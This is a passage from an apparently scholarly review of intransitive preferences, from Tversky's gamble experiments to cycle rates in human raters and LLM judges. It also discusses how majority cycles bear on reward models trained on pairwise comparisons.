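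Their own model is a mixture of transitive rankings. Testing it for five gambles means checking 20 triangle inequalities, each of which requires three choice probabilities around a loop to sum to at most 2. The student with the clear cycle above chose a over c 70 percent of the time, c over e 60 percent and e over a 85 percent. These sum to 2.15, which breaks one inequality, and the student broke six in all. With only 20 choices per pair, however, deviations this large arise by chance about a third of the time (p = 0.34). Six of the eight students broke at least one inequality, but only one did so significantly, and another was borderline (p = 0.05).

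Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 undergraduates at the University of Illinois, without screening anyone. Each student judged three sets of five gambles. One set copied Tversky's, with payoffs raised to between $22.40 and $28. In another, all the gambles had the same expected value of $8.80, which should make the trade-offs harder. The third offered prizes such as 40 movie rentals or 15 sandwiches. Students chose between each pair of gambles within a set 20 times, and with filler questions mixed in, each made 818 choices.

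| Gambles | Students who broke an inequality | Significantly |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky's, with higher payoffs | 4 of 18 | 1 |
| Equal expected value | 8 of 18 | 1 |
| Prizes other than money | 6 of 18 | 0 |

The same student accounts for both significant results. Two in 54 is slightly fewer than a 5 percent error rate would produce if nobody were intransitive. The researchers simulated data from 1,000 randomly chosen sets of probabilities that violate the model, and their test rejected the model in 77 percent of cases. The test therefore has reasonable power against large violations. It cannot detect mild cycles, such as one with choice probabilities of 0.6, because these satisfy the triangle inequality.

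### Frequencies and patterns

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, objects that the frequencies for each pair hide the information that matters most. Imagine two people who each judge three pairs once in each of 100 rounds:

| Verdicts in one round | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking A, B, C | 33 | 0 |
| Ranking C, A, B | 33 | 0 |
| Ranking B, C, A | 34 | 0 |
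| Cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A | 0 | 66 |
| Cycle B ≻ A ≻ C ≻ B | 0 | 34 |

The first person's preferences are transitive in every round, and the second person's are transitive in none. But both choose A over B 66 times, B over C 66 or 67 times, and C over A 66 or 67 times. These frequencies satisfy the triangle inequality in both cases, so a test based on them gives the same result for both people.

If every choice were independent of every other, the expected number of cycles would follow from the choice frequencies alone. Regenwetter and colleagues assume independence, and put fillers between repetitions to make it plausible. Birnbaum checked this assumption on their data. If choices were independent and preferences stable, two rounds close together should agree no more often than two rounds far apart. For 15 of the 18 students, agreement fell with the distance between rounds, and the median correlation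 was −0.58. The students' preferences seem to have drifted during the experiment.

The ranking model also doesn't allow for mistakes. Birnbaum points out that someone who lifts two gold coins of 100 and 105 grams will judge the lighter one heavier about 20 percent of the time. Those answers come from misjudging the weight, not from a ranking that puts the lighter coin first.

His alternative, the true-and-error model, assumes that a person's true preferences stay fixed within a round, though they may change between rounds, and that each verdict has its own chance of error. To separate errors from preferences, the researcher shows each pair twice per round. If e is the error rate for a pair, the two verdicts differ with probability

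$$2e(1-e)$$

because exactly one of them has to be wrong. If 18 percent of repeated verdicts differ, e is 0.10. If p is the share of rounds in which the person truly prefers A, she picks A both times with probability

$$p(1-e)^2+(1-p)e^2$$

either by choosing correctly twice or by making the same mistake twice. With three pairs there are eight possible patterns of verdicts per round, and their frequencies show how much of the time each set of true preferences, cyclic or not, was in force. Birnbaum gives invented data in which one cycle turns up in 71 of 200 rounds while the frequencies still satisfy the triangle inequality. The true-and-error model attributes 66 percent of the rounds to a truly cyclic preference.

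Few people appear to be intransitive when the model is applied to real choices. *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 2007) reports an experiment in which 327 people chose between versions of Tversky's gambles with prizes 100 times as large. When shown gambles a and b a second time, for example, 71 people reversed their choice, compared with about 146 expected if the two choices were independent. Under the model, an estimated 1 percent of people were truly intransitive on one set of three gambles. Of the 183 most consistent participants, 77 percent followed one ranking of the gambles and 9 percent followed its reverse.

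Birnbaum therefore rejects the method of Regenwetter and colleagues but largely accepts their conclusion. He suspects that a few of Tversky's subjects were genuinely intransitive and finds a possible case in the newer data. In 12 of 20 rounds, one student made the same four choices, which together formed a cycle. Independent choices from transitive rankings would produce that pattern in at most 32 percent of rounds, so 12 occurrences are unlikely (p = 0.008). In the test by Regenwetter and colleagues, the student's choices broke the triangle inequalities, but not significantly (p = 0.09). Birnbaum could have picked any four of the five gambles, though, so he leaves open whether the result is real.

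Birnbaum also doubts that lexicographic semiorders explain the cycles that do occur. A rule that compares gambles one attribute at a time should ignore any attribute on which they are equal, so changing a probability that both gambles share should not change the choice. Birnbaum and Gutierrez offered people a choice between two gambles, one paying $4.25 or $3.25 and the other $7.25 or $1.25, with the same probability of the higher prize in both. When that probability was 5 percent, 95 percent of people chose the first gamble, but only 7 percent did when it was 95 percent. Birnbaum (2010) found few people whose choices fit any lexicographic semiorder. He explains Tversky's cycles more simply, arguing that two discs with almost equal black parts can look identical, so people treat the chances as the same and choose by the payoff.

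Birnbaum later developed formal tests of independence, with p-values from random reshufflings of the data. In *Reply*, Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), including Regenwetter, object that the tests' false-alarm rate is unknown and that their results do not replicate within the same participant. According to the rejoinder, *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, Cha and colleagues conceded that methods based on frequencies misdiagnose Birnbaum's hypothetical examples, but claimed that true-and-error models either fail in the same cases or become untestable. The rejoinder disputes this claim. Choices are independent under a true-and-error model only in special cases, such as when the person has the same true preferences throughout, and data can contradict the model. The concession matters more for judging transitivity than the dispute over false alarms, because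 acceptable frequencies then can't rule out cyclic preferences.

### What response times add

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, use response times to try to separate preference from noise. They rely on the observation, which psychologists have made since the nineteenth century, that people make fewer errors and respond faster when a choice is easier. In their model, a person has a strength of preference for each pair of options, A and B, which is positive if she prefers A and negative if she prefers B. Each time she chooses, random noise with an average of zero shifts that strength. She picks A if the result is positive and B if it is negative, and she picks faster the further it is from zero.

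Frequencies alone don't reveal the average strength in this model. If the result is +1 on 60 percent of occasions and −2 on the other 40 percent, she picks A more often, but the average is −0.2, in favour of B. Response times would give this away, because her choices of B would be the fast ones. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that a person prefers A, whatever the shape of the noise, if

$$P(\text{chooses A within } t \text{ seconds})\ \ge\ P(\text{chooses B within } t \text{ seconds})\quad\text{for every } t.$$

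The reason is that a fast choice is a strong one in this model. If S is the strength on a given occasion, its average can be written as

$$E[S]=\int_0^\infty \big[P(S>s)-P(S<-s)\big]\,ds.$$

Each level s corresponds to some response time t, and a strength beyond s in either direction means the choice was made before t. If A is ahead at every t, the expression in brackets is never negative, so the average isn't negative either.

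Suppose someone picks A in 12 of 20 comparisons and B in 8. If every choice of B took less than a second and every choice of A took longer, B leads 8 to 0 after one second, and researchers using the method can't infer a preference. If A leads throughout, they infer that the person prefers A. When they can infer a preference for every pair in a closed chain, such as A and B, B and C, and C and A, they can check whether those preferences form a cycle.

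They applied the method to two existing datasets of choices between gambles much like Tversky's. In one, 60 people judged each pair 12 times in each of four conditions. In the other, 30 people judged each pair 20 times in a brain scanner.

| Average across people | 60 people | 30 people |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a revealed preference | 57% | 77% |
| Closed chains with every preference revealed | 21% | 54% |
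| Cycles among those chains | 19% | 14% |
| Violations of weak stochastic transitivity that the method confirms | 19% | 40% |

The 19 and 14 percent in the third row are the shares of chains that were intransitive, among those in which the method could settle every pair. They are not shares of people or choices. The share for each person ranged from 2 to 40 percent in the first dataset and from 0 to 50 percent in the second.

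In many of the most common cycles, as in Tversky's, people accepted several small trades between payoff and probability, then undid them all with one large trade. But the direction of the trades varied. Tversky's students took the money in small steps and the probability in the large one. In the most common cycle in the larger dataset, people did the opposite, giving up $1.27 twice for slightly better chances, then giving up the better chances to get the money back. A person would do this if they ignored small differences in payoff rather than in probability, so the reversal doesn't count against rules that ignore small differences in general.

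Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that no model with transitive preferences and noise can explain these cycles. That conclusion depends on two assumptions, one of which is that response times reflect strength of preference. The adviser described earlier always picked the meeting place closest to where she was teaching, and her combined choices formed a cycle. If she took equally long over every choice, the place she picked more often in each pair would be ahead at every moment, and the method would classify her preferences as cyclic even though each choice followed a ranking.

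The proof also concerns exact probabilities, but the researchers estimated them from 12 or 20 choices per pair. Someone who chose by tossing a coin would sometimes pick one option often enough to meet the condition by luck. If that happened for all three pairs in a triple, the apparent preferences would form a cycle a quarter of the time. The researchers are right that skewed noise can't explain the cycles if their model holds, but small samples might explain some of them.

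Other analyses put the share of intransitive people well above Birnbaum's 1 percent. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report that Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter, using the brain-scanner data, found 7 of the 30 participants best described by models that allow intransitivity. Ranyard, Montgomery and Konstantinidis (2020), in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, found that a simplified additive difference model that allows cycles described 14 of the same 30 people well. A good fit is a weaker criterion than the best fit, which may explain part of the difference between the two counts. Birnbaum also reanalysed an experiment by Butler and Pogrebna and found cyclic preferences at least part of the time in 7 of 22 people. Butler and Pogrebna had modelled their gambles on intransitive dice, so that people who prefer whichever gamble is more likely to beat the other would have cyclic preferences.

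Researchers have since asked which rule people follow. In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and Luckman (2024) compare accounts in which a strength on one attribute can make up for a weakness on another with accounts, such as the lexicographic semiorder, in which it can't.

### From gambles to answers

The experiments with gambles show that some people's preferences can form cycles when the options are designed to encourage them. Small changes to the gambles made a large difference. Tversky showed three sets of gambles to 36 other students. Thirteen met his screening criterion with the original set, but only 6 did when he doubled the steps in probability, and 8 did when he shrank the steps in payoff. Answers to a prompt seldom form a series in which accuracy rises by barely visible steps while clarity falls. The rates from gambles are therefore a poor guide to how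 often raters prefer answers in a cycle, and are probably too high for ordinary pairs.

Cycles also occur in choices other than gambles. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite studies in which people frequently violated transitivity when choosing between sound systems, flight plans and software packages. Like answers, these products differ in many respects. The evidence of intransitivity is weaker for medical treatments and potential sexual partners, so having many attributes isn't enough to make people's choices intransitive.

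How raters compare answers probably also affects whether their preferences are transitive. Tversky expected people to judge each option as a whole when they see the options one after another, and to compare attribute by attribute when the attributes come one after another. He gave the example of election campaigns, where candidates may each present their whole programme or may debate one issue at a time. A rater who reads two long answers in turn is closer to judging each as a whole, which favours transitivity. A form that asks which answer is more accurate, then which is clearer, then which is better overall may push her towards comparing attribute by attribute. This extrapolates from Tversky's argument, which he did not test on texts.

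The methods are also harder to use on answers. Someone who has read two answers closely will remember them, so 20 repetitions would hardly be independent, even with fillers in between. Response times include reading time, which depends on the length of the text and how much of it the rater skips. Birnbaum's approach is easier to adapt, because it needs only two verdicts per pair in each round and can combine rounds from many people.

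Researchers could apply Tversky's design to answers by writing five versions of one answer, each correcting one more minor error and adding a little more clutter than the one before. A rater who ignores small differences in accuracy should prefer the tidier version in every neighbouring pair, but prefer the last version to the first because it is more accurate.

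## How often judgements of texts form cycles

Researchers can't adjust the accuracy or clarity of a text as precisely as they can set the odds and prizes of a gamble, so they usually start from existing texts, collect judgements on every pair and count the contradictions. The best counts for human raters are for arguments and web pages. The counts for answers to questions come from model judges.

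### Arguments from debate websites

Habernal and Gurevych, in *Which argument is more convincing?* (2016), asked whether "more convincing than" is a strict total order. They collected comments of 10 to 110 words from two debate websites, on 32 topics. Each topic had 25 to 35 comments, all on the same side of a debate, such as in favour of mandatory physical education in schools. They paired every comment with every other on its topic, which gave 16,927 pairs, and five crowd workers judged each pair. The workers could choose either comment or call the two equally convincing, and they had to write a short reason.

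The workers' reasons suggest that cycles were possible, because they didn't judge every pair by the same criterion. They praised some arguments for citing facts, and others for their logic, their moral basis or their attention to both sides.

Because the five verdicts on a pair often differed, Habernal and Gurevych used a statistical program that estimates how competent each worker is and which label is most likely to be right. They set aside the 5 percent of pairs with the least certain labels. For each topic, they then drew a graph in which each argument is a point and each pair's label is an arrow from the more convincing argument to the less convincing one. They added the arrows one at a time and dropped any pair whose arrow closed a cycle. The number of dropped pairs is therefore a rough measure of how far the labels were from forming a ranking.

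The order of adding pairs matters, because early arrows stay and later ones have to fit in with them. To rank the pairs by reliability, the researchers gave each one the weight

$$w=\sigma\Big(\sum_{\text{agree}} c_v-10\sum_{\text{disagree}} c_v\Big)$$

where c_v is the estimated competence of worker v, and the sums run over the workers who agreed and disagreed with the pair's final label. If all five workers have a competence of 1 and agree, the weight is 0.99. With one dissenter it is 0.002, so sorting by weight mostly puts the unanimous pairs first.

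The average topic had 529 pairs, of which 26 had uncertain labels and 103 were ties. The table shows how many of the remaining pairs the researchers had to drop.

| Order of adding pairs | Dropped, ties removed beforehand (400 pairs) | Dropped, ties kept (503 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Most reliable first | 35 (9%) | 132 (26%) |
| Random | 42 (11%) | 162 (32%) |
| Least reliable first | 60 (15%) | 208 (41%) |

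After removing ties, Habernal and Gurevych could add an average of 199 pairs per topic before a cycle appeared if they started with the most reliable pairs, but only 37 if they started with the least reliable. Cycles therefore came mostly from pairs on which the workers disagreed. They concluded that convincingness has the properties of a strict total order when ties are prohibited.

Nine percent is low compared with what chance would produce. If the 400 verdicts had been coin tosses, the researchers would almost certainly have had to drop at least 17 percent of them to fit any ranking of the 33 arguments, as one can show by counting the possible rankings. But the 9 percent is a share of pairs, not of triples. If the dropped verdicts were reversals scattered at random over a ranking, about 8 percent of triples would be cyclic (0.91² × 0.09 + 0.09² × 0.91). If they mostly concerned arguments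 of similar quality, the share would be lower, because reversing two neighbours in a ranking creates no cycle.

The conclusion still goes further than the data, which support only the claim that the workers' strict preferences nearly fit a ranking. Workers could declare ties, and the researchers later deleted the tied pairs, about a fifth of those with a reliable label. Each tie violates connectedness.

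Habernal and Gurevych also support their conclusion with a "transitivity score", but it is weak evidence of whether the original judgements were transitive, because they calculated it after removing every cycle. By then, no arrow could contradict a chain of arrows. When a direct arrow and a longer chain both lead from one argument to another, the score is the length of the longest chain divided by that of the direct arrow, which is 1. The average was 10.8 when they added the most reliable pairs first. It was slightly higher, at 11.3, when they started with the least reliable pairs, although they then had to drop the most pairs.

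The results don't show whether individual workers were consistent either. About 3,900 workers gave an average of 22 verdicts each, so the verdicts on the three pairs in a triple came largely from different people. Habernal and Gurevych in effect tested the majority's preferences, giving more weight to competent workers.

When the researchers kept the ties, they merged tied arguments into one point. This is a harsh test because it assumes that ties are transitive. Suppose A ties with B, B ties with C, and A beats C, as can happen when a reader notices only differences above some threshold. Merging turns the three arguments into one point, and "A beats C" becomes an arrow from that point to itself, which counts as a cycle. This seems to have happened often. With the most reliable pairs first, the first cycle was on average only 1.5 arrows long, so it must have been a single arrow of this kind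 in at least about half of the topics. Habernal and Gurevych infer that people judge "more convincing" more consistently than "equally convincing". That fits the data, but a reader who scored arguments with perfect consistency and called differences below a threshold ties would also fail the test.

### Web pages and search queries

Trained assessors who judge every pair themselves almost never produce a cycle. In *Here or There* (Carterette, Bennett and colleagues, 2008), six Microsoft employees with experience of judging search results compared web pages for 51 queries. Each query had about 12 pages on average, and the assessors could not declare ties. When an assessor preferred one page to a second and the second to a third, she also preferred the first to the third more than 99 percent of the time on average, and no assessor fell below 98 percent.

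If judges chose by coin toss, A would beat C in 50 percent of the chains where A beats B and B beats C, even though 75 percent of triples would be free of cycles. The figures differ because a cycle contains three such chains and a ranking of three pages contains only one. For the same reason, if 1 percent of the chains fail, only about 0.3 percent of the triples are cycles.

Each assessor had an almost perfect ranking, but the assessors often disagreed with each other. When one preferred page A to page B, another who compared the same two pages made the same choice only about 75 percent of the time.

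The design may have helped the assessors be consistent. The page an assessor preferred stayed on the screen for the next comparison, which reminded her of her last verdict. A page she marked as bad didn't appear again, so she couldn't contradict herself about it later. She also followed written guidelines on what makes a page relevant. The median verdict took 2.9 seconds, which suggests that assessors relied on a quick overall impression of each page. Raters who work through two long answers point by point may be more prone to cycles.

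Crowds also produce few cycles when they cannot declare a tie. In the experiment by Hui and Berberich, majority verdicts without a tie option were transitive in 96 percent of triples overall, and in 91 to 100 percent depending on the query. With a tie option, the range across queries was 60 to 93 percent. Workers also agreed less with each other when they could declare ties. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.50 without the option and 0.25 with it.

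The 96 percent is less impressive given how the pages were chosen. For each query, Hui and Berberich used 12 pages, of which experts had graded four highly relevant, four relevant and four irrelevant. If workers always prefer the page with the higher grade, a triple can form a cycle only when all three pages have the same grade, which is true of 12 of the 220 triples. If workers also choose at random between pages of the same grade, an average of only 3 triples will be cycles, and 98.6 percent will be transitive. The observed rate is therefore compatible with workers ordering the three grades but not the pages within each grade.

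Workers also had to pass test questions whose correct answers came from the same kind of expert grades, so the researchers had already excluded many people who would have ordered the pages differently. This limits what we can infer from the result about reward models. Several answers from good language models may all deserve the same grade, and the question is then whether people can order answers within that grade.

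### Why comparison data contain few testable triples

To find a cycle in one person's preferences, researchers need that person's separate judgements of all three pairs among three answers. Most data for reward models don't include these. On Arena, a visitor writes a prompt, sees two answers and votes, so there is usually no third answer to compare. In many other datasets, one rater judges each pair once. People who judge several answers together often rank them, as the participants in *PRISM-X* did, and a ranking cannot contain a cycle.

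A large set of comparisons doesn't necessarily show how often judgements form cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) combines three existing sources into 1.3 million comparisons of long answers to about 300,000 questions, an average of more than four per question. But in SHP-2, by far the largest source, preferences are inferred from comments on Reddit and Stack Exchange. Comment A counts as preferred to comment B if A appeared later and still has a higher score from readers' votes, a rule that can't produce cycles.

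SHP-2 treats comment A as preferred to comment B when A was posted later and has a higher score. This rule cannot produce a cycle, because if A is later and higher-scoring than B, and B is later and higher-scoring than C, then A is later and higher-scoring than C. When the later comment has the lower score, the rule doesn't rank the pair. The preferences in SHP-2 therefore form a strict partial order by construction, regardless of what the voters preferred.

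Even when several people judge each pair, a dataset may contain few complete triples. Chawla and colleagues describe a collection of 4,030 jokes in which each joke appears in 14 pairs and five people judged each pair, for a total of 28,210 pairs and about 141,000 verdicts. If the jokes were paired at random, only about 370 triples would have verdicts on all three pairs.

The votes on the jokes contradict every possible ranking, because a chain of wins leads from any joke to any other. But under the usual definition, a single vote for one joke over another counts as a win, so ordinary disagreement between people could explain these chains.

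### Cycle rates of model judges

Researchers can easily use a model to compare every pair in a large set of texts. Pokharel and colleagues report that earlier work found intransitivity to be common in such judges, to vary between models and tasks, and to be worse in weaker judges. They also find that when models compared homeless households or emergency patients by priority, Llama had the fewest cycles within a run, but Qwen's rankings agreed most from one run to the next.

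One of the earlier studies, *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), by Yi Xu and colleagues, found that violations of transitivity concentrate on texts of similar quality, according to Brocai and Becker's *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026). Cycles can distort leaderboards that compare every chatbot with one fixed baseline. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. With B as the baseline, A wins and C loses, so A ranks above C even though the judge prefers C to A. With A as the baseline, C ranks above B even though the judge prefers B to C. To address this, Xu and colleagues compare every chatbot with every other and fit Bradley–Terry scores.

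Jahan and colleagues tested three judges on long answers. They asked each model for its verdict three times and kept the majority. They counted a triple as testable only if the verdicts on A against B and on B against C formed a chain. If B wins or loses both comparisons, the third verdict can't create a cycle. The violation rates therefore look higher than rates for all triples, and coin tosses would again give 50 percent. If the researchers labelled the answers A, B and C arbitrarily, a rate v among testable triples corresponds to

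$$c=\frac{v}{3-2v}$$

among all triples, because every cycle is testable but only a third of the rankings are.

| Judge | Violations among testable triples | Implied share of all triples | Agreement with human verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 1.6% | 69.4% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 12.2% | 4.4% | 68.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 15.3% | 5.7% | 68.3% |

By this calculation, the judges' cycle rates are close to the 4 percent that Hui and Berberich found for crowd judgements without ties. GPT-4o violated transitivity a third as often as Gemini but agreed with people barely more often. All three models are now out of date, so the rates may not hold for current judges.

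### When contradictory verdicts count as ties

Brocai and Becker found no cycles. They tested six small judges on two sets of 200 texts. One set was excerpts from school texts, and the judges chose which of two excerpts was easier to understand. The other was student essays on a single assignment, and the judges chose the better of two essays. Each judge saw every pair twice, in opposite orders, and the researchers treated the pair as a tie if the judge's two verdicts contradicted each other.

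For every judge on both sets, the share of triples that were cycles rounded to 0.0 percent. In every violation, the judge either preferred A to B and B to C but tied A with C, or tied A with B and B with C but not A with C. The table shows some of the results and the rates a judge would produce by tossing a coin for every verdict.

| Judge and texts | Same verdict after a swap | Cycles | One tie | Two ties |
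|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, essays | 79% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, excerpts | 80% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 9.5% |
| Ministral-3-14B, essays | 83% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B, excerpts | 76% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B, excerpts | 22% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B, essays | 34% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 29.3% |
| Coin tosses | 50% | 3.1% | 18.8% | 37.5% |

The method partly explains the absence of cycles. A cycle now requires six verdicts that all point the same way around the loop, so coin tosses would produce one in 3 percent of triples, compared with 25 percent when each pair gets a single verdict. For the noisy but orderly rater from the earlier example, the rate would fall from 22 percent to 2.5 percent. Still, these judges produced fewer cycles than either would, so their firm preferences were close to transitive.

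The share of violations closely tracked how often a judge changed its verdict after a swap, with a correlation of 0.93. A simple position effect can explain this. Suppose a judge gives each text a fixed score, adds a bonus d to whichever text comes first, and picks the higher total. If the scores are more than d apart, the same text wins in both orders. If they are closer, the first text wins each time, and the researchers record a tie. The judge therefore prefers A to B exactly when

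$$r(A)>r(B)+d,$$

which is Luce's semiorder with d as the threshold. Such a judge violates transitivity only in triples with two ties.

In all its contradictory pairs, Gemma-3-4B chose the text that came first, and all its violations of transitivity had two ties. Its ranking of the essays correlated with the human grades almost as well as GPT-5.4-mini's, at about 0.67 for both, although its verdicts changed far more often. Brocai and Becker argue that such contradictions matter little for a ranking because they mostly occur between texts of similar quality. They also cite *TrustJudge* (2026), in which ties accounted for 85 to 90 percent of violations.

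Brocai and Becker had to construct ties from contradictory verdicts, and model judges seldom declare ties themselves. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) compared answers that followed formatting instructions equally well but differed in tone or length. In direct comparisons, four judges called only 2 to 7 percent of the pairs ties. When the judges scored each answer separately, they gave equal scores to 85 to 93 percent of the pairs.

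In a second test, Tripathi and colleagues made the losing answer in each pair more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This changed the judges' preference in about 35 percent of cases when they compared the answers directly, but only 9 percent when they scored each answer separately. If assertiveness decides one pair, length another and flattery a third, the three verdicts can form a cycle even among answers of equal quality. A judge that always favours the more assertive answer can still rank answers transitively.

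### One ordering or several

Chawla and colleagues estimated choice probabilities for seven open-weight models by showing them every pair of items repeatedly, in both orders and with four versions of the instructions. The four tasks, with 50 items each, were to pick the funnier joke, the person a driverless car should sacrifice, the larger US city and the isotope with the longer half-life.

The researchers tested strong stochastic transitivity. They arranged each triple by the items' average win rates, with A highest and C lowest, and calculated how far P(A,C) fell short, on average, of the minimum that this condition sets:

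$$D=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(A,B,C)\in T}\max\big(\max(P(A,B),P(B,C))-P(A,C),\,0\big)$$

where T is the set of triples. Because even an orderly judge produces some shortfall in a finite sample, they simulated 1,000 datasets from a judge whose choice probabilities depend only on the difference between two items' average win rates. They rejected this benchmark for nearly every model and task. On jokes, the shortfall exceeded the simulated one by between 1 and 6 percentage points, depending on the model, with the instructions and order held fixed.

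Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering with independent noise can explain the verdicts. This is slightly too strong, because their benchmark is an approximation that they justify only for scores that are close together. A judge with one set of widely spread scores might not fit it exactly.

They propose that each model switches between several orderings. In their mixture, the model draws one of up to five orderings for each comparison, then either chooses at random or follows that ordering's Bradley–Terry scores. The effective number of orderings, which gives little weight to rare ones, ranged from 1.0 to 3.5 on jokes, though the fit behind the highest value was unreliable. The mixture predicted unseen pairs better than a single set of scores mainly for half-lives and the driverless car, with little or no improvement on jokes.

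Several orderings can't explain all of the violations. Gemma 3 12B's shortfall exceeded the simulated one by 2.8 percentage points on jokes and 4.1 on half-lives, but the mixture fit produced only one ordering for it in each task, and the researchers had just rejected a single ordering with independent noise. Some pairs may be harder to compare than others, which can violate strong stochastic transitivity even if the ordering never changes. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't distinguish several orderings from correlated noise, and that they have no independent evidence that the orderings exist.

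The city task shows that a judge can violate transitivity even when the correct answers form a strict total order. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third of the 50 cities by population in two of its fitted orderings and 41st in the most common one. Denver's population is a fixed fact, so the contradiction comes from the model's unreliable knowledge. Inconsistent judgements of two answers may likewise reflect uncertainty about the facts rather than a conflict between values.

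Brocai and Becker found that model judges never produced a cycle, while Chawla and colleagues found that no single ordering explains models' choices. Both results can be true, because strong stochastic transitivity can fail without a cycle. Chawla and colleagues do give an example of a cycle, in which GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. However, their main measure doesn't show how common such cycles are.

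The methods also make different findings more likely. Brocai and Becker had two verdicts per pair and turned disagreements into ties, so a 60 percent preference could look the same as a 90 percent one. Chawla and colleagues could detect that difference, but they tested jokes and moral dilemmas, where people also apply different standards. School texts that range from easy to difficult are probably simpler to rank. Repeatedly sampling judgements of the student essays would help show whether the method or the material matters more.

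Neither study settles how often people's judgements form cycles. Swapping the order of the answers changes model judges' verdicts far more than people's, so many of the ties in Brocai and Becker's data may not occur with people. A model judge also starts each comparison afresh, whereas a person who has just preferred A to B and B to C may remember this when she compares A with C. The judges in Jahan and colleagues' test matched human verdicts in only about 69 percent of comparisons, which makes them poor substitutes for people when the question is whether those verdicts are consistent with one another.

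Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixture of orderings to human choices about the driverless car from the Moral Machine, a public experiment. In the most common ordering, with 59 percent of the weight, people protected children and pregnant women. In the next, with 26 percent, they protected doctors and executives instead. The remaining 15 percent followed neither pattern. Because the data pool votes from many people, we can't tell from the fit whether individuals switched between these orderings or each kept to one.

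## How consistent raters produce an inconsistent majority

A majority can contradict itself even if every rater keeps to one ranking. Suppose three raters agree on the grades from an earlier example, which put the answers in the order ABC for accuracy, BCA for clarity and CAB for brevity. But each rater ranks the answers by a different criterion alone. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

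This is Condorcet's paradox, named after the French mathematician who described it in 1785. The raters agree about the answers' qualities and disagree only about which quality matters. Because the cycle comes from that disagreement rather than from noise, asking the same raters again would not remove it, and neither would adding more raters who hold the three views in equal numbers.

### How often raters disagree, and about what

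Two people who compare the same pair of texts pick the same one roughly three times in four. The trained assessors of web pages described earlier agreed at that rate, and the crowd workers' kappa of 0.50 implies the same rate if they picked left and right equally often. The best-known figures for language models' answers are from 2022. OpenAI's labelers for InstructGPT agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers about 63 percent of the time. Current models may write answers that are harder to tell apart, but many datasets can't be used to update these figures because only one person judges each pair.

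An agreement rate doesn't show how likely cycles are. Two raters would agree about 75 percent of the time if every pair of answers had an 85 percent majority, but also if raters were unanimous on half of the pairs and evenly split on the rest. When every rater has a ranking, narrow majorities can form a cycle among three answers but majorities of 85 percent can't, because the three majorities in such a cycle average at most two thirds.

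Some of the disagreement between raters is also each rater's own wavering. Let q be the probability that a given rater picks A over B. If q varies from rater to rater, two verdicts by one rater agree more often than two verdicts by different raters, and the difference is

$$\text{agreement with oneself}-\text{agreement with others}=2\,\mathrm{Var}(q).$$

If seven raters in ten always pick A and the other three always pick B, each rater agrees with herself every time, but two raters chosen at random agree only 58 percent of the time. If every rater instead has a 70 percent chance of picking A each time, self-agreement and agreement between raters are both 58 percent. Researchers therefore need both rates from the same data to tell these cases apart. The 68 percent self-agreement in the memory study is no higher than most of the rates between people above, but it comes from different answers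 and a scale that allows ties, so we can't subtract one from the other.

Raters may also disagree because they are answering different questions. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a verdict but doesn't reach the reward model, such as who the rater is or what her instructions were. They studied instructions with Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, where raters judged half of the pairs by which answer was more helpful and honest, and the other half by which was more harmless. They trained models that output a range of possible scores for each answer, then calculated how much of the variation in scores the text itself explained:

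| Training data | Scores follow a bell curve | Scores fall into fixed categories |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness verdicts | 89% | 63% |
| Harmlessness verdicts | 77% | 53% |
| Both together | 53% | 41% |

A developer who saw only the pooled verdicts might conclude that the raters had conflicting values, when much of the conflict came from the instructions. Pooling the verdicts also affects which answers a reward model scores higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested ordinary reward models on pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on harmlessness verdicts scored the harmful answer higher in 4 percent of cases, the one trained on helpfulness verdicts in 52 percent, and the one trained on both in 25 percent.

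Developers can separate the verdicts by instruction if they recorded which one each rater received. That record doesn't help when raters interpret the same instruction differently, for instance if some take "better" to mean "more complete" and others "quicker to read". Narrower questions would reduce this kind of disagreement but probably not remove it, since the web-page assessors often disagreed despite their written guidelines.

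### Why more answers make a majority cycle more likely

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) argue that majority cycles are almost certain once there are enough answers. They assume that every rater strictly ranks all n answers. In the simplest version of their model, the raters' rankings are independent and every possible ranking is equally likely, an assumption voting theorists call impartial culture.

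Each of three raters can rank three answers in six ways, which gives 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations. The majority forms a cycle if the raters hold ABC, BCA and CAB, or the reverse rankings CBA, ACB and BAC. Each set can be assigned to the raters in six ways, so 12 of the 216 combinations, or one in 18, produce a cycle.

With more answers, we can divide them into separate groups of three. A rater could produce a random ranking by giving each answer a random number and sorting the numbers, so how she ranks A, B and C is independent of how she ranks D, E and F. Each group therefore has its own one-in-18 chance of a cycle, and

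$$P(\text{no majority cycle})\le\left(\frac{17}{18}\right)^{\lfloor n/3\rfloor}$$

where the exponent is the number of complete groups.

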